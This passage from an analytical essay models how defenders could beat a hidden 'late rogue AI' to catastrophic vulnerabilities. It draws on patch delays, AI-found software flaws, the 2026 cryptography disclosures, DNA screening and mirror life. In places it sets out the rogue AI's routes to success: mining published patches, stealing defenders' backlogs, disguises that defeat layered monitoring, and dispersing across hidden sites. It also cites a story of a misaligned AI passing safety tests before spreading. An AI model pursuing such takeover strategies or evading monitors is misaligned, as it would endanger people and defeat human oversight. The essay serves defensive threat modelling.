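Suppose there are ten vulnerabilities and the latecomer would need 20 years on average to find a given one. If closing a vulnerability takes a year, aτ is 0.05. With R at 99, this delay raises the risk from about 10 per cent to 45 per cent.

| Closing delay | R = 99 | R = 999 | Unlimited search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 month | 13% | 5% | 4% |
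| 3 months | 20% | 13% | 12% |
| 1 year | 45% | 40% | 39% |
| 5 years | 93% | 92% | 92% |

The last column shows the risk if defenders find all ten vulnerabilities the instant the race begins. With a one-year delay, that risk is still 39 per cent, and more searching cannot bring it lower.

In the one-year case, doubling the defenders' search cuts the risk only from 45 to 42 per cent, while halving the delay cuts it to 30 per cent. In general, halving the delay reduces the risk more than doubling the search when closing a vulnerability takes longer than finding it. Here the defenders need about two and a half months on average to find a given vulnerability, so this applies to any delay longer than that. The comparison leaves out how hard each change would be, and renting twice as many chips may be much easier than halving the length of a vaccine trial.

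The latecomer may also face a delay, because it has to turn a discovery into an attack. The risk then depends on the difference between the two delays. If closing takes a year and preparing the attack takes six months, the risk is 30 per cent, the same as if closing took six months and the attack were instant. If preparing the attack also takes a year, the risk is back to 10 per cent. If it takes 18 months, the risk is below 1 per cent, because the defenders can find a vulnerability up to six months after the latecomer does and still close it in time. Slow closing is therefore most dangerous for vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit at once, as is often the case in software.

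Closing times also vary, and the latecomer's opportunity depends on their total. Ten vulnerabilities that each stay open for a year after the defenders find them give the latecomer the same opportunity as one that stays open for ten years and nine that the defenders close immediately. Even if the typical delay is a few days, a single vulnerability that takes a decade to close can therefore give the latecomer a large opportunity.

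A head start helps the defenders because they can begin closing vulnerabilities before the latecomer appears. It helps less with vulnerabilities that new technology creates later. With one new vulnerability a year, R at 99 and instant closing, the latecomer has about a 40 per cent chance of reaching at least one first over 50 years. If each vulnerability takes a year to close and the latecomer needs 20 years on average to find one, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

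### When repairs have to queue

The delay depends on how much other work is waiting. Suppose a team can fix 100 flaws a month and 80 new ones come in. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and repair times, the average time from report to repair is 1/(100 − 80) months, or about a day and a half. If 99 come in, the average is a month. If 120 come in, the backlog grows by 20 every month and the delay grows without limit.

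*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines such a queue with a race between defenders and attackers. In its model, new flaws appear at a steady average rate. The defenders take a random time to discover each flaw, then add it to the queue for patching. Attackers discover it too, and each active attacker attracts others, as when criminals copy a successful method. Attackers leave once they have exploited the flaw.

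The main result is that the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of the number of attackers is below both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity (the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which flaws arrive). Above that threshold, most flaws are still exploited a limited number of times, but the few that stay open unusually long are exploited so often that the average is infinite. The lower of the two defensive rates sets the limit, so raising the higher one does little good.

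In the paper's example, the net growth rate of attackers is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average. Cosandal and colleagues then suppose that AI doubles both sides' abilities. Patching capacity doubles from 1 to 2 while flaws still arrive at a rate of 0.8, so spare capacity rises sixfold, to 1.2. The discovery rate only doubles, to 0.5. The attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55, because they join twice as fast but leave at the same rate. Attackers now multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, so the expected number of exploits is unbounded.

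That would be alarming for a company that loses money with every break-in, but a catastrophe needs only one exploit, so the number of exploits is the wrong measure. The same equations also give the probability that the defenders patch a flaw before any attacker finds it. With the paper's numbers, doubling both sides' abilities raises this probability from about 13 to 23 per cent. An attacker therefore becomes less likely to find the flaw before it is patched, even though the same acceleration makes the number of exploits unbounded. The paper's result also depends on a crowd of imitators, which is a doubtful description of a single hidden AI, although copies of that AI could act as the imitators.

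An earlier model by two of the same researchers gives a different result for equal acceleration. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) speed up the arrival, exploitation and repair of vulnerabilities fourfold. The number of open vulnerabilities at any time and the share that attackers exploit don't change, but successful exploits per unit of time quadruple, from 2.06 to 8.24.

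The two models differ mainly in what AI accelerates. Cosandal and colleagues hold the arrival of new vulnerabilities constant, whereas Yun and colleagues let it rise with everything else. Under the second assumption, the backlog stays the same but the annual risk rises, which matters for a civilisation that can't survive a single success by the latecomer. In the example with one new vulnerability a year and a one-year delay, the latecomer has about a 6 per cent chance of success each year. If invention, search and closing all go four times as fast, the chance per vulnerability is the same, but four appear every year and the annual risk rises to about 21 per cent.

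Cosandal and colleagues also find that the best way to divide a fixed budget between discovery and patching is to make the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. With 0.3 new flaws per unit of time and a budget of 0.7, defenders should spend 0.5 on patching and 0.2 on discovery. This assumes that a unit of patching uses as much of the budget as a unit of discovery, which may not hold when AI can search with few resources but people still have to test and approve repairs.

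A sudden improvement in search can create a backlog even for a team that normally keeps up. In the long run, defenders can't discover flaws faster than programmers create them, but a better AI model may uncover years of accumulated flaws within weeks. If a team that fixes 100 flaws a month and receives 80 new ones also gets 1,000 old ones at once, it needs 50 months to catch up. Doubling its capacity cuts this to just over eight months, because its spare capacity rises from 20 to 120 a month.

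Defenders could fix the most dangerous flaws first, but in Cosandal's model they patch flaws in the order they discover them, and in Yun's every flaw has the same priority. If defenders can recognise the ten catastrophic flaws among 1,000 ordinary ones, they can fix those ten in days. Prioritising works well when the danger is obvious. It works less well when a flaw looks minor until somebody combines it with two others, and it doesn't help when the repair itself is slow.

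Real repair times vary enormously. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws that defenders discovered and fixed in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long delays were far more common than they would be under the exponential distribution that simple models assume. Since the total time that vulnerabilities stay open determines the late rogue AI's chances, a few neglected flaws could account for much of the risk.

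### What happened to the flaws that AI found

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software. By July, when the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the evidence, the project had reportedly produced 23,019 candidate flaws but only 126 published entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Backlog can't explain the whole gap, because some candidates are false alarms or duplicates, and companies often wait until they have a fix before they publish an entry. Still, the gap suggests that confirming, repairing and announcing flaws takes much longer than suspecting them.

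VulnCheck's review found little sign that attackers were benefiting. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the firm identified 1,061 published flaws discovered with the help of AI in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, the same rate as for all flaws published in that period. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.2 per cent.

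The figure is reassuring about ordinary crime, at least for those months. Glasswing ran for less than half of the period, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI began only in May. The figure also excludes any flaws that attackers found but defenders had not found and published. And 1.3 per cent would be a poor record in a race where one loss is final. If a late rogue AI had the same chance with each of ten catastrophic vulnerabilities, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one.

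VulnCheck also found that attackers were getting faster. For the flaws they exploited, the average time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Defenders also had more patches to install. Microsoft's monthly security update in July covered 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206, set a month earlier.

A determined attacker can move faster than average. Cosandal and colleagues cite a campaign, reported in September 2026, that exploited recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program organisations use to manage printing. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and carry out the attacks. The agents were running their own commands on a victim's machine in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

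### How a patch reveals the flaw

The last part of the delay is often the most dangerous, because a published patch reveals the flaw it repairs and so makes users easier to attack until they install it. Anybody can compare the old version of the program with the new one, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong. In open-source projects, the change may be public before the release that includes it. With commercial software, an attacker has to compare the finished programs instead of the source code. That used to take skill and patience, but AI agents are well suited to it.

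In the formula, publishing a patch abruptly raises the latecomer's rate of discovery. Suppose it would need 20 years on average to find a flaw by itself, but only a day with the patch. During three months of secret repair work, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. Within a week of the patch's publication, it is almost certain to understand the flaw.

The outcome then depends on how many machines are still unpatched. If half of the remaining machines install the patch each week and a catastrophe requires a tenth of the original number, the latecomer has about 23 days after publication to launch its attack. If it needs only one particular machine, such as the controller of a chemical plant, the average installation speed is irrelevant.

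Defenders usually can't finish their work in secret and then install the patch everywhere at once, though that would be ideal. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* gives several reasons. Large organisations test updates before installing them, because a bad update can break the systems they depend on. Many older devices have no security team to write patches, and some can't be patched at all. Schneier also isn't confident that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, since a repair requires a broader understanding of how the system behaves. A commenter on the essay added that organisations under strict safety rules can't install fixes immediately, and expected those rules to take years to change.

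AI could remove some of these obstacles. Schneier suggests that it might write patches more reliably and test them on a simulated copy of an organisation's systems, which would let customers install them sooner. For software that nobody can repair, it could examine incoming data and block attacks before they reach the flaw. But software makers currently decide when to release patches, so customers would need the right to change the software themselves. Even if the aligned AIs in this scenario had a patch ready within minutes, they might still have to wait for permission to install it.

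A backlog can also leak. Defenders who find vulnerabilities faster than they close them build up a list of working routes to disaster, and a latecomer that steals the list doesn't need to search. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 2 per cent. If the defenders take ten years to close everything on the list, the chance that somebody steals it first is 18 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if they take six months. A larger R doesn't reduce this risk, and may raise it by making the list longer. The defenders therefore have reason to search only as fast as they can close what they find, or at least to store the findings in separate places.

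### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

Cryptography provides the clearest recent case of incumbents finding a serious vulnerability and then having to close it slowly. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved replacements that rely on different mathematics. The switch to these replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, had already begun when AI gave people another reason to hurry.

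On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies disclosed that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch immediately. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice the same day.

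Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic described their part in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some internet cryptography. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks.

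OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses they reported privately are unrelated to the research on lattices, another kind of mathematics used in cryptography, that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research describes a theoretical quantum attack related to the new standards, and outside cryptographers judged that it doesn't threaten those standards in practice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also treats the private discovery as separate from the lattice research. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the private discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

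Nobody has said publicly whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. "Separately" means only that they worked independently, so the joint statement is compatible with full, partial or no overlap. If they found the same ones, two well-equipped searches overlapped heavily, and defenders could hope to find most of what a similar latecomer would. If they found different ones, each company missed at least one weakness that the other found, and there may well be more that both missed.

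There is also no list of the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' clues, including a secondhand claim that one widely used method is broken and advice to assume that the two main families of web encryption are affected. None of this is confirmed. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred a likely target from which algorithms the NSA's guidance had singled out. Telling people what to stop using therefore gives attackers a hint about where to look, much as a patch shows them which lines of code changed.

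Even the news that a weakness exists may help a latecomer. OpenAI started its successful search on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two famous problems. Similarly, a rogue AI that had been dividing its chips among many kinds of mathematics would have a good reason to put them all into cryptography if it heard that somebody had found a weakness there.

If the defenders reveal too little, however, the people who have to act may not believe them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies' joint statement was partly meant to calm things down, but it gave no technical details that would let outsiders check the danger themselves.

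### Did the incumbents find it first?

The companies found the weaknesses before any attacker is known to have used them, and reported them instead of exploiting them, as defenders are supposed to do in this scenario. But an attacker who had found them earlier would have had good reason to keep that secret, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that no attacker found them first.

Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew. Only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. In 2014, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a popular encryption library, for at least two years and had exploited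 it. The NSA denied this.

Incumbents can have motives for leaving a vulnerability open. An intelligence agency that can read a rival's messages loses that ability when everyone switches to better encryption. The closing delay then starts only when the agency decides that the danger outweighs the benefit, or when somebody else makes the same discovery and reports it. Incumbents who aren't allied with each other are especially likely to have such motives.

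The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing, and in their statement they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

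The closing-delay formula partly supports each side. More searching may reveal further weaknesses that the defenders need to know about. But if the remedy for all of them is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, and everybody is already switching as fast as possible, finding another weakness in the old methods creates another secret that could leak without speeding up the switch. Searching for weaknesses in the new standards could still help, because a discovery there would change what people should install.

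### Closing it takes years

OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner. Most organisations will take much longer. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* gives the NCSC's targets as 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for everything. Whitehouse considers this timetable sufficient, though the NCSC is keeping it under review. Soghoian reports, however, that NIST told organisations to speed up aggressively and plans to announce earlier dates for retiring the old methods.

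Suppose, for illustration, that a latecomer would need ten years on average to find one of these weaknesses at its present speed. The table shows its chance of finding the weakness before each deadline, counting from December 2026.

| Who finishes the switch | Time from December 2026 | Chance at constant search speed | Chance if search gets four times faster every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | about 7 months | 6% | 9% |
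| Highest-priority British services | about 4 years | 33% | almost 100% |
| All British services covered | about 8 years | 55% | almost 100% |

A long delay looks much worse in the last column. If AI keeps making searches more efficient, the latecomer does most of its searching near the end of the delay, so the final year before the deadline is far more dangerous than the first. A timetable that was reasonable when mathematics advanced at human speed may be much too slow now. But the fourfold improvement is an assumption, and a weakness doesn't always lead to a practical attack. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit this one.

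Part of the delay comes from hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists components that may be impossible to update after purchase, including the hardware that checks whether a device's basic software is genuine. Owners will have to replace some of this equipment, but first they have to inventory systems that may be decades old to find where they use the old cryptography.

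Switching to better encryption also can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, which they can still read if the old method fails. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. For that information, the vulnerability will remain open until it no longer needs to be secret.

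But for much of Britain's internet traffic, the work of closing the weaknesses began years before anyone told the government about them. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption, introduced in preparation for quantum computers, already protects about 70 per cent of that traffic. A surprise in an area with no replacement would have been far harder to deal with, because defenders would have had to invent and test one first.

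Some of the remaining delay is worth keeping, because a rushed change can bring down important systems. Soghoian compares a hurried switch to correcting the dates in the world's computers for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Richard Horne, the chief executive of the NCSC, recommends a "measured approach" for most users but urges organisations with critical systems to keep to the agency's deadlines. The AI agents in the hacking contests often broke services while repairing flaws, and the same mistake in a hospital or a power grid could harm people even without an attack.

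## Defences that do not need a complete list of threats

Companies adopted post-quantum encryption to guard against quantum computers, but it also protected much of Britain's internet traffic against weaknesses that AI had yet to find. With enough general defences like this, defenders don't need to find every vulnerability.

In the simple race, a general defence lowers K, the number of vulnerabilities, instead of raising R, the defenders' advantage in search speed. If it blocks 90 of 100 vulnerabilities when R is 99, the latecomer's chance of success falls from 63 to 10 per cent. The defenders would have to search about ten times as fast to get the same result. They don't need to know which 90 vulnerabilities the defence blocks, and once it is in place there is no delay in closing them.

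### Software without whole classes of flaw

Many serious software flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Older languages such as C leave it to programmers to avoid these errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically, by rejecting the faulty code or stopping the program before it does any damage.

The best evidence comes from Android, Google's phone software. Google reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 as its programmers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages. These made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. Google left most of the old code as it was, and the flaws there became rarer as people found and fixed them. But the change took five years at a company that controls its own code, and memory-safe languages do not prevent faulty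 logic, excessive permissions or stolen passwords.

Memory-safe languages may be most valuable where searching for flaws works worst. In the HoF-Bench test, nine of the 11 flaws that every AI model missed were in C code. Some of those nine may not have been memory errors, but a defender who rewrites C code in a memory-safe language removes its memory errors without having to find them.

Formal proof can rule out more. Programmers write a precise description of what the software should do, and a computer checks a proof that the code always does it. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C, after roughly 20 person-years of work. A US military research programme later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one part of its computer, but they couldn't get from there to the flight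 controls.

More searching doesn't seem to weaken this kind of defence. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that automatic tests had found more than 325 bugs in compilers. They tested CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof for most of its code, for about six years of processor time and found no wrong results from the proved part. The few bugs they found were in parts the proof didn't cover.

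A proof about software holds only if its description of the software and its assumptions about the hardware are correct. In 2018, researchers revealed the Spectre flaws, which let programs extract secrets by exploiting how processors predict which instructions to run next. Most software proofs had assumed that processors didn't leak information this way. Buterin, whose essay Kokotajlo reposted, also expects bugs to survive where people struggle to say exactly what they want, and in software where security matters little. He argues that neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive, and that manufacturers should design critical hardware so that others can verify it. His evidence that bugs are becoming rarer is a trend line from an AI-written survey, which is much weaker evidence than the Android figures.

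The main obstacle to formal proof has been its cost, and AI is removing that obstacle. A model that can write and check a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in 17 hours could probably prove a lot of software correct. Schneier thinks AI might eventually make new code essentially free of vulnerabilities. He expects attackers to respond by deceiving users, exploiting loopholes in what a system is supposed to allow, or manipulating the defenders' AIs. A late rogue AI could do all three without finding any bugs.

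### Clean air, masks and early warning

Clean indoor air is a general defence against diseases that spread through the air. Filters remove particles whatever microbe they carry, and ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of nearly all microbes. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 per cent of susceptible children in Philadelphia-area classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54 per cent in classrooms without them. In a Lima experiment that Rod Escombe and colleagues reported in 2009, guinea pigs breathed air from a hospital ward with tuberculosis patients. With ultraviolet lamps on in the ward, 9.5 per cent became infected, compared with 35 per cent when the air was untreated. This reduction is close to Buterin's guess that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4.

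Results across whole communities are less impressive. Later school trials found little benefit, perhaps because the children also met on buses and elsewhere. In 2025, Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues reported only about 12 per cent fewer respiratory infections with ultraviolet lamps in South Australian care homes. If clean air cuts transmission fourfold in the buildings that have it, but only half of all infections happen there, overall transmission falls by a factor of 1.6. A patient who would have infected three others would then still infect almost two on average.

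The need for wide coverage also slows deployment. Someone can put a portable filter in a room in minutes, but ventilation equipment often lasts 15 years or more, so improving buildings only when their owners replace that equipment would take decades. Clean air doesn't stop diseases that spread through food, water, insects or touch.

Protective masks are faster to use if people already have them. An N95 mask has to block at least 95 per cent of particles of about the hardest size to catch, and reusable masks with better filters can last for years. But people have to wear them properly. In a large trial in rural Bangladesh, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent and reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9 per cent. Most of the participants had cloth or surgical masks, so the trial is weak evidence of what N95s could do for essential workers in an emergency. Masks also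 cannot protect people who were infected before the warning.

The warning could come from monitoring sewage or air. A PCR test looks for known genetic sequences, whereas broad sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in the sample and can reveal a new virus. In 2022, routine tests found poliovirus in London's sewage although doctors had seen no paralysed patients. This shows that sewage can reveal hidden infections, but the laboratories were looking for polio, so it is weaker evidence that anyone would recognise an unfamiliar virus.

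Suppose a disease begins with 100 people in a city of 10 million and the number infected doubles every three days. Monitoring that detects it when 1 per cent of the city is infected gives a warning after 30 days. If the monitoring is ten times as sensitive, the warning comes ten days earlier. Those ten days are valuable if people already have masks at home, but much less so if factories still have to make them. A disease that spread silently for months would escape monitoring only if sequencing also missed it.

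Defences against natural epidemics are easier to justify because nobody has to believe in rogue AI to support them. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that, after new US rules on DNA orders, the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall argued for spending more on vaccines, hospitals and other preparations, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) likewise calls for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics and treatments that use AI.

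RAND treats preparation as a deterrent, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). But deterrence may not work on a late rogue AI with nothing to lose. Buterin acknowledges that the biological defences he describes don't cover mirror bacteria or tiny armed drones.

### Screening DNA orders

Defenders can also withhold what an attacker needs. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies, some of which check who the customer is and compare each order with known pathogens and toxins.

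Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found a serious gap in this defence. They used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, then ran about 76,000 of the designs through the programs that screen DNA orders. The programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. One program flagged only about 23 per cent of them, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

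The researchers then worked with the screening companies on software patches. Their related report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, says the patched software detected, on average, 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. eWeek's figure is 72 per cent, probably because it includes designs less likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the altered versions might not be harmful at all, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

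A 3 per cent failure rate in screening would be alarming if an attacker could keep trying without consequences. But if each flagged order led investigators to the customer, the attacker would effectively have one attempt. Screening is therefore more useful when companies report suspicious orders than when they only refuse them. There is little experience of how this works against a real attacker. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins.

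DNA screening still relies on a list of known dangers. The patches help screening programs recognise altered versions of those dangers, but Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that such comparisons become less reliable as AI designs sequences unlike anything in nature. Checking customers doesn't require a list of sequences, but a late rogue AI could get around it through an accomplice with a genuine laboratory.

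In November 2026, the US government replaced its voluntary guidance on DNA screening with a binding policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. A government agency will test those suppliers' screening programs. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to refuse jobs that a verified program hasn't approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers or the many machines already in use. Gronvall adds that people can also alter DNA without ordering any made from scratch.

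Screening by only some DNA suppliers is much weaker against a late rogue AI than against a careless customer. If 95 of 100 suppliers screen their orders, a customer who chooses at random is screened 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker who knows which five don't screen can always avoid it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and argues for making screening part of US–Chinese talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests a commercial route, in which foreign companies adopt screening because they want to sell to American customers.

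### Mirror life and the decision not to build it

Defenders can sometimes withhold a dangerous thing by never making it. The clearest example is mirror bacteria, the hypothetical microbes that Barak and Greenblatt argued about. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create these bacteria, concluded that nobody should.

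Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without provoking an effective response. Many natural predators of bacteria would probably leave mirror bacteria alone too. Adamala and colleagues called their analysis uncertain, but they couldn't rule out fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that drugs or resistant crops could stop the spread, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. They therefore knew of no adequate way to close this catastrophic vulnerability after a release.

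But they had found it early. They estimated that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that funders refuse to support efforts to make the bacteria and that nobody make certain key components, so that anyone who tried to make them would face several difficult and expensive steps. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since some could make useful drugs.

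Governments and international organisations have started to respond. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeated the estimate of at least a decade and warned that developing treatments for every affected species would probably be impossible. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that further progress could make the work cheaper and let more people attempt it, according to BBC Science Focus. A US policy published in July added mirror organisms to its list of prohibited research (Wain-Hobson, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). But the policy works by withholding federal money, and 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government has passed a law against creating mirror life.

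Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that such restrictions have to come before anyone creates mirror life, because containment may be impossible afterwards and there are few reliable warning signs. They want the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that somebody else is, and to work openly with China, because secrecy could start the race they want to avoid.

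A rogue AI has no reason to respect any of these agreements, but scientists' restraint still slows it down, because it has to do more of the research itself. Greenblatt guesses that the work would take 50 biologists ten years. If other people's research supplied 90 per cent of it, a secret team of the same size could finish in one year. If the authorities had a 30 per cent chance of discovering the team each year, it would have a 70 per cent chance of staying hidden for one year, but less than a 3 per cent chance for ten.

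This protection will weaken as legitimate research makes the remaining steps easier. Think Global Health warns that once mirror bacteria become feasible, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated bad actor. So restraint mainly gives the defenders time to find a countermeasure or get better at detecting secret projects.

### Stopping the latecomer before it finishes

The defenders don't need to close a vulnerability if they catch the latecomer before it finds one. Suppose that the latecomer would find an open vulnerability after D months on average, and that the defenders would stop it after T months on average. If both times are random in the same way as in the simple race, the latecomer succeeds with probability

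T/(T + D)

If the rogue AI needs ten months and the defenders need two, the AI succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. In the table, D stays at ten months.

| Average time to stop the latecomer | Its chance of success |
|---|---|
| Half a month | 5% |
| 1 month | 9% |
| 2 months | 17% |
| 6 months | 38% |
| 2 years | 71% |

If the latecomer also needs six months to turn its discovery into an attack, and the defenders keep looking for the latecomer throughout, its chance at T = 2 falls from 17 per cent to below 1 per cent. Catching the latecomer therefore works better against attacks that need equipment or materials than against those it can launch at once.

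Splitting its computing power equally among ten hidden sites raises the late AI's chance of success only from 17 to 18 per cent, if the defenders take two months on average to find each site. But if the AI can replace sites as fast as it loses them, the defenders may never find them all.

Ordinary hacking gives a rough idea of how quickly defenders can detect an intruder. The security firm Mandiant reported that intruders spent a median of 11 days in a victim's network in 2024 before somebody noticed, down from 416 days in 2011. The figure leaves out intrusions that nobody ever noticed. Removing an intruder from one network is also much easier than finding every copy of an AI.

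Stopping one late rogue AI doesn't protect the world from the next. If ten appear over the years, and each has a 17 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 per cent. General defences are less exposed to this problem, because clean air or software proved correct stays in place for all ten.

### When the attacker has to be lucky every time

Defenders usually have to close every gap while an attacker needs to find only one, but this reverses when the attacker has to carry out a plan with many steps. Suppose a plan has eight steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If the steps are independent and noticing any one of them is enough to stop the plan, the rogue AI completes all eight only 17 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 8), so the defenders usually win despite having only a 20 per cent chance of noticing each step.

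The steps may not be independent. A convincing false identity could protect every purchase the latecomer makes, and a hacked monitoring system could hide everything. Suppose the latecomer's cover is good 70 per cent of the time, giving each step a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and poor the other 30 per cent, giving each step a 45 per cent chance. The average per step is still 80 per cent, but the whole eight-step plan now goes unnoticed 46 per cent of the time. In the extreme case where one disguise hides either every step or none, the plan goes unnoticed 80 per cent of the time.

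Defenders can make the steps more independent by having different organisations watch for different things. A bank, a DNA company and a data-centre owner are less likely to fall for the same deception than one agency that gets all its information from a single system. They also need to share what they notice, since a strange payment or order may look harmless by itself.

The latecomer can choose a shorter plan, and with three steps instead of eight it has a 51 per cent chance of remaining unnoticed. It can also try again if the defenders stop a plan without identifying who was behind it. Five independent attempts at the eight-step plan would give it a 60 per cent chance of completing at least one. Noticing a step is also of little use to the defenders if nobody acts on it.

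### One weak domain

Defenders often combine several imperfect measures, which safety engineers compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin recommend this approach, but their "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defence fails if attack wins in even one domain where winning is enough for a takeover.

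The theorem is true almost by definition, but it shows where an additional layer is worth having. Suppose there are three routes to catastrophe. Two have four independent layers of defence and the third has only one. If each layer stops 80 per cent of attacks, an attack succeeds 0.16 per cent of the time on either of the first two routes and 20 per cent of the time on the third. A latecomer that knows this will choose the third. Adding more layers to the other two doesn't help, but adding a second layer to the third cuts the risk to 4 per cent.

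The main question is whether an attacker could cause a catastrophe through a single domain. Barten and Martin judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in hacking, but they call these assessments speculative. They also tell a story in which a misaligned logistics AI passes its safety tests and then spreads through its partners' computers, until separate monitoring systems detect it and people shut it down. The story illustrates how layered defences could work but isn't evidence that they would. In the comments, Herd argued that such defences might hold against an AI of roughly human ability but not against one that could innovate far beyond that level. He expected them to provide months or years of extra time.

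A latecomer less capable than the defenders' AIs is closer to the case where Herd thinks these defences could work. If it becomes more capable than those AIs, it might find a route outside every class of attack the defenders have blocked.

### Protecting targets or hunting attackers

Buterin wants defenders to concentrate on making the world harder to attack, which he calls armouring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves. He argues that hunting every possible attacker would take a single power that watches the whole world, and that other countries would see its preparations as a threat. A powerful AI might also take over the surveillance system and use it for its own attack.

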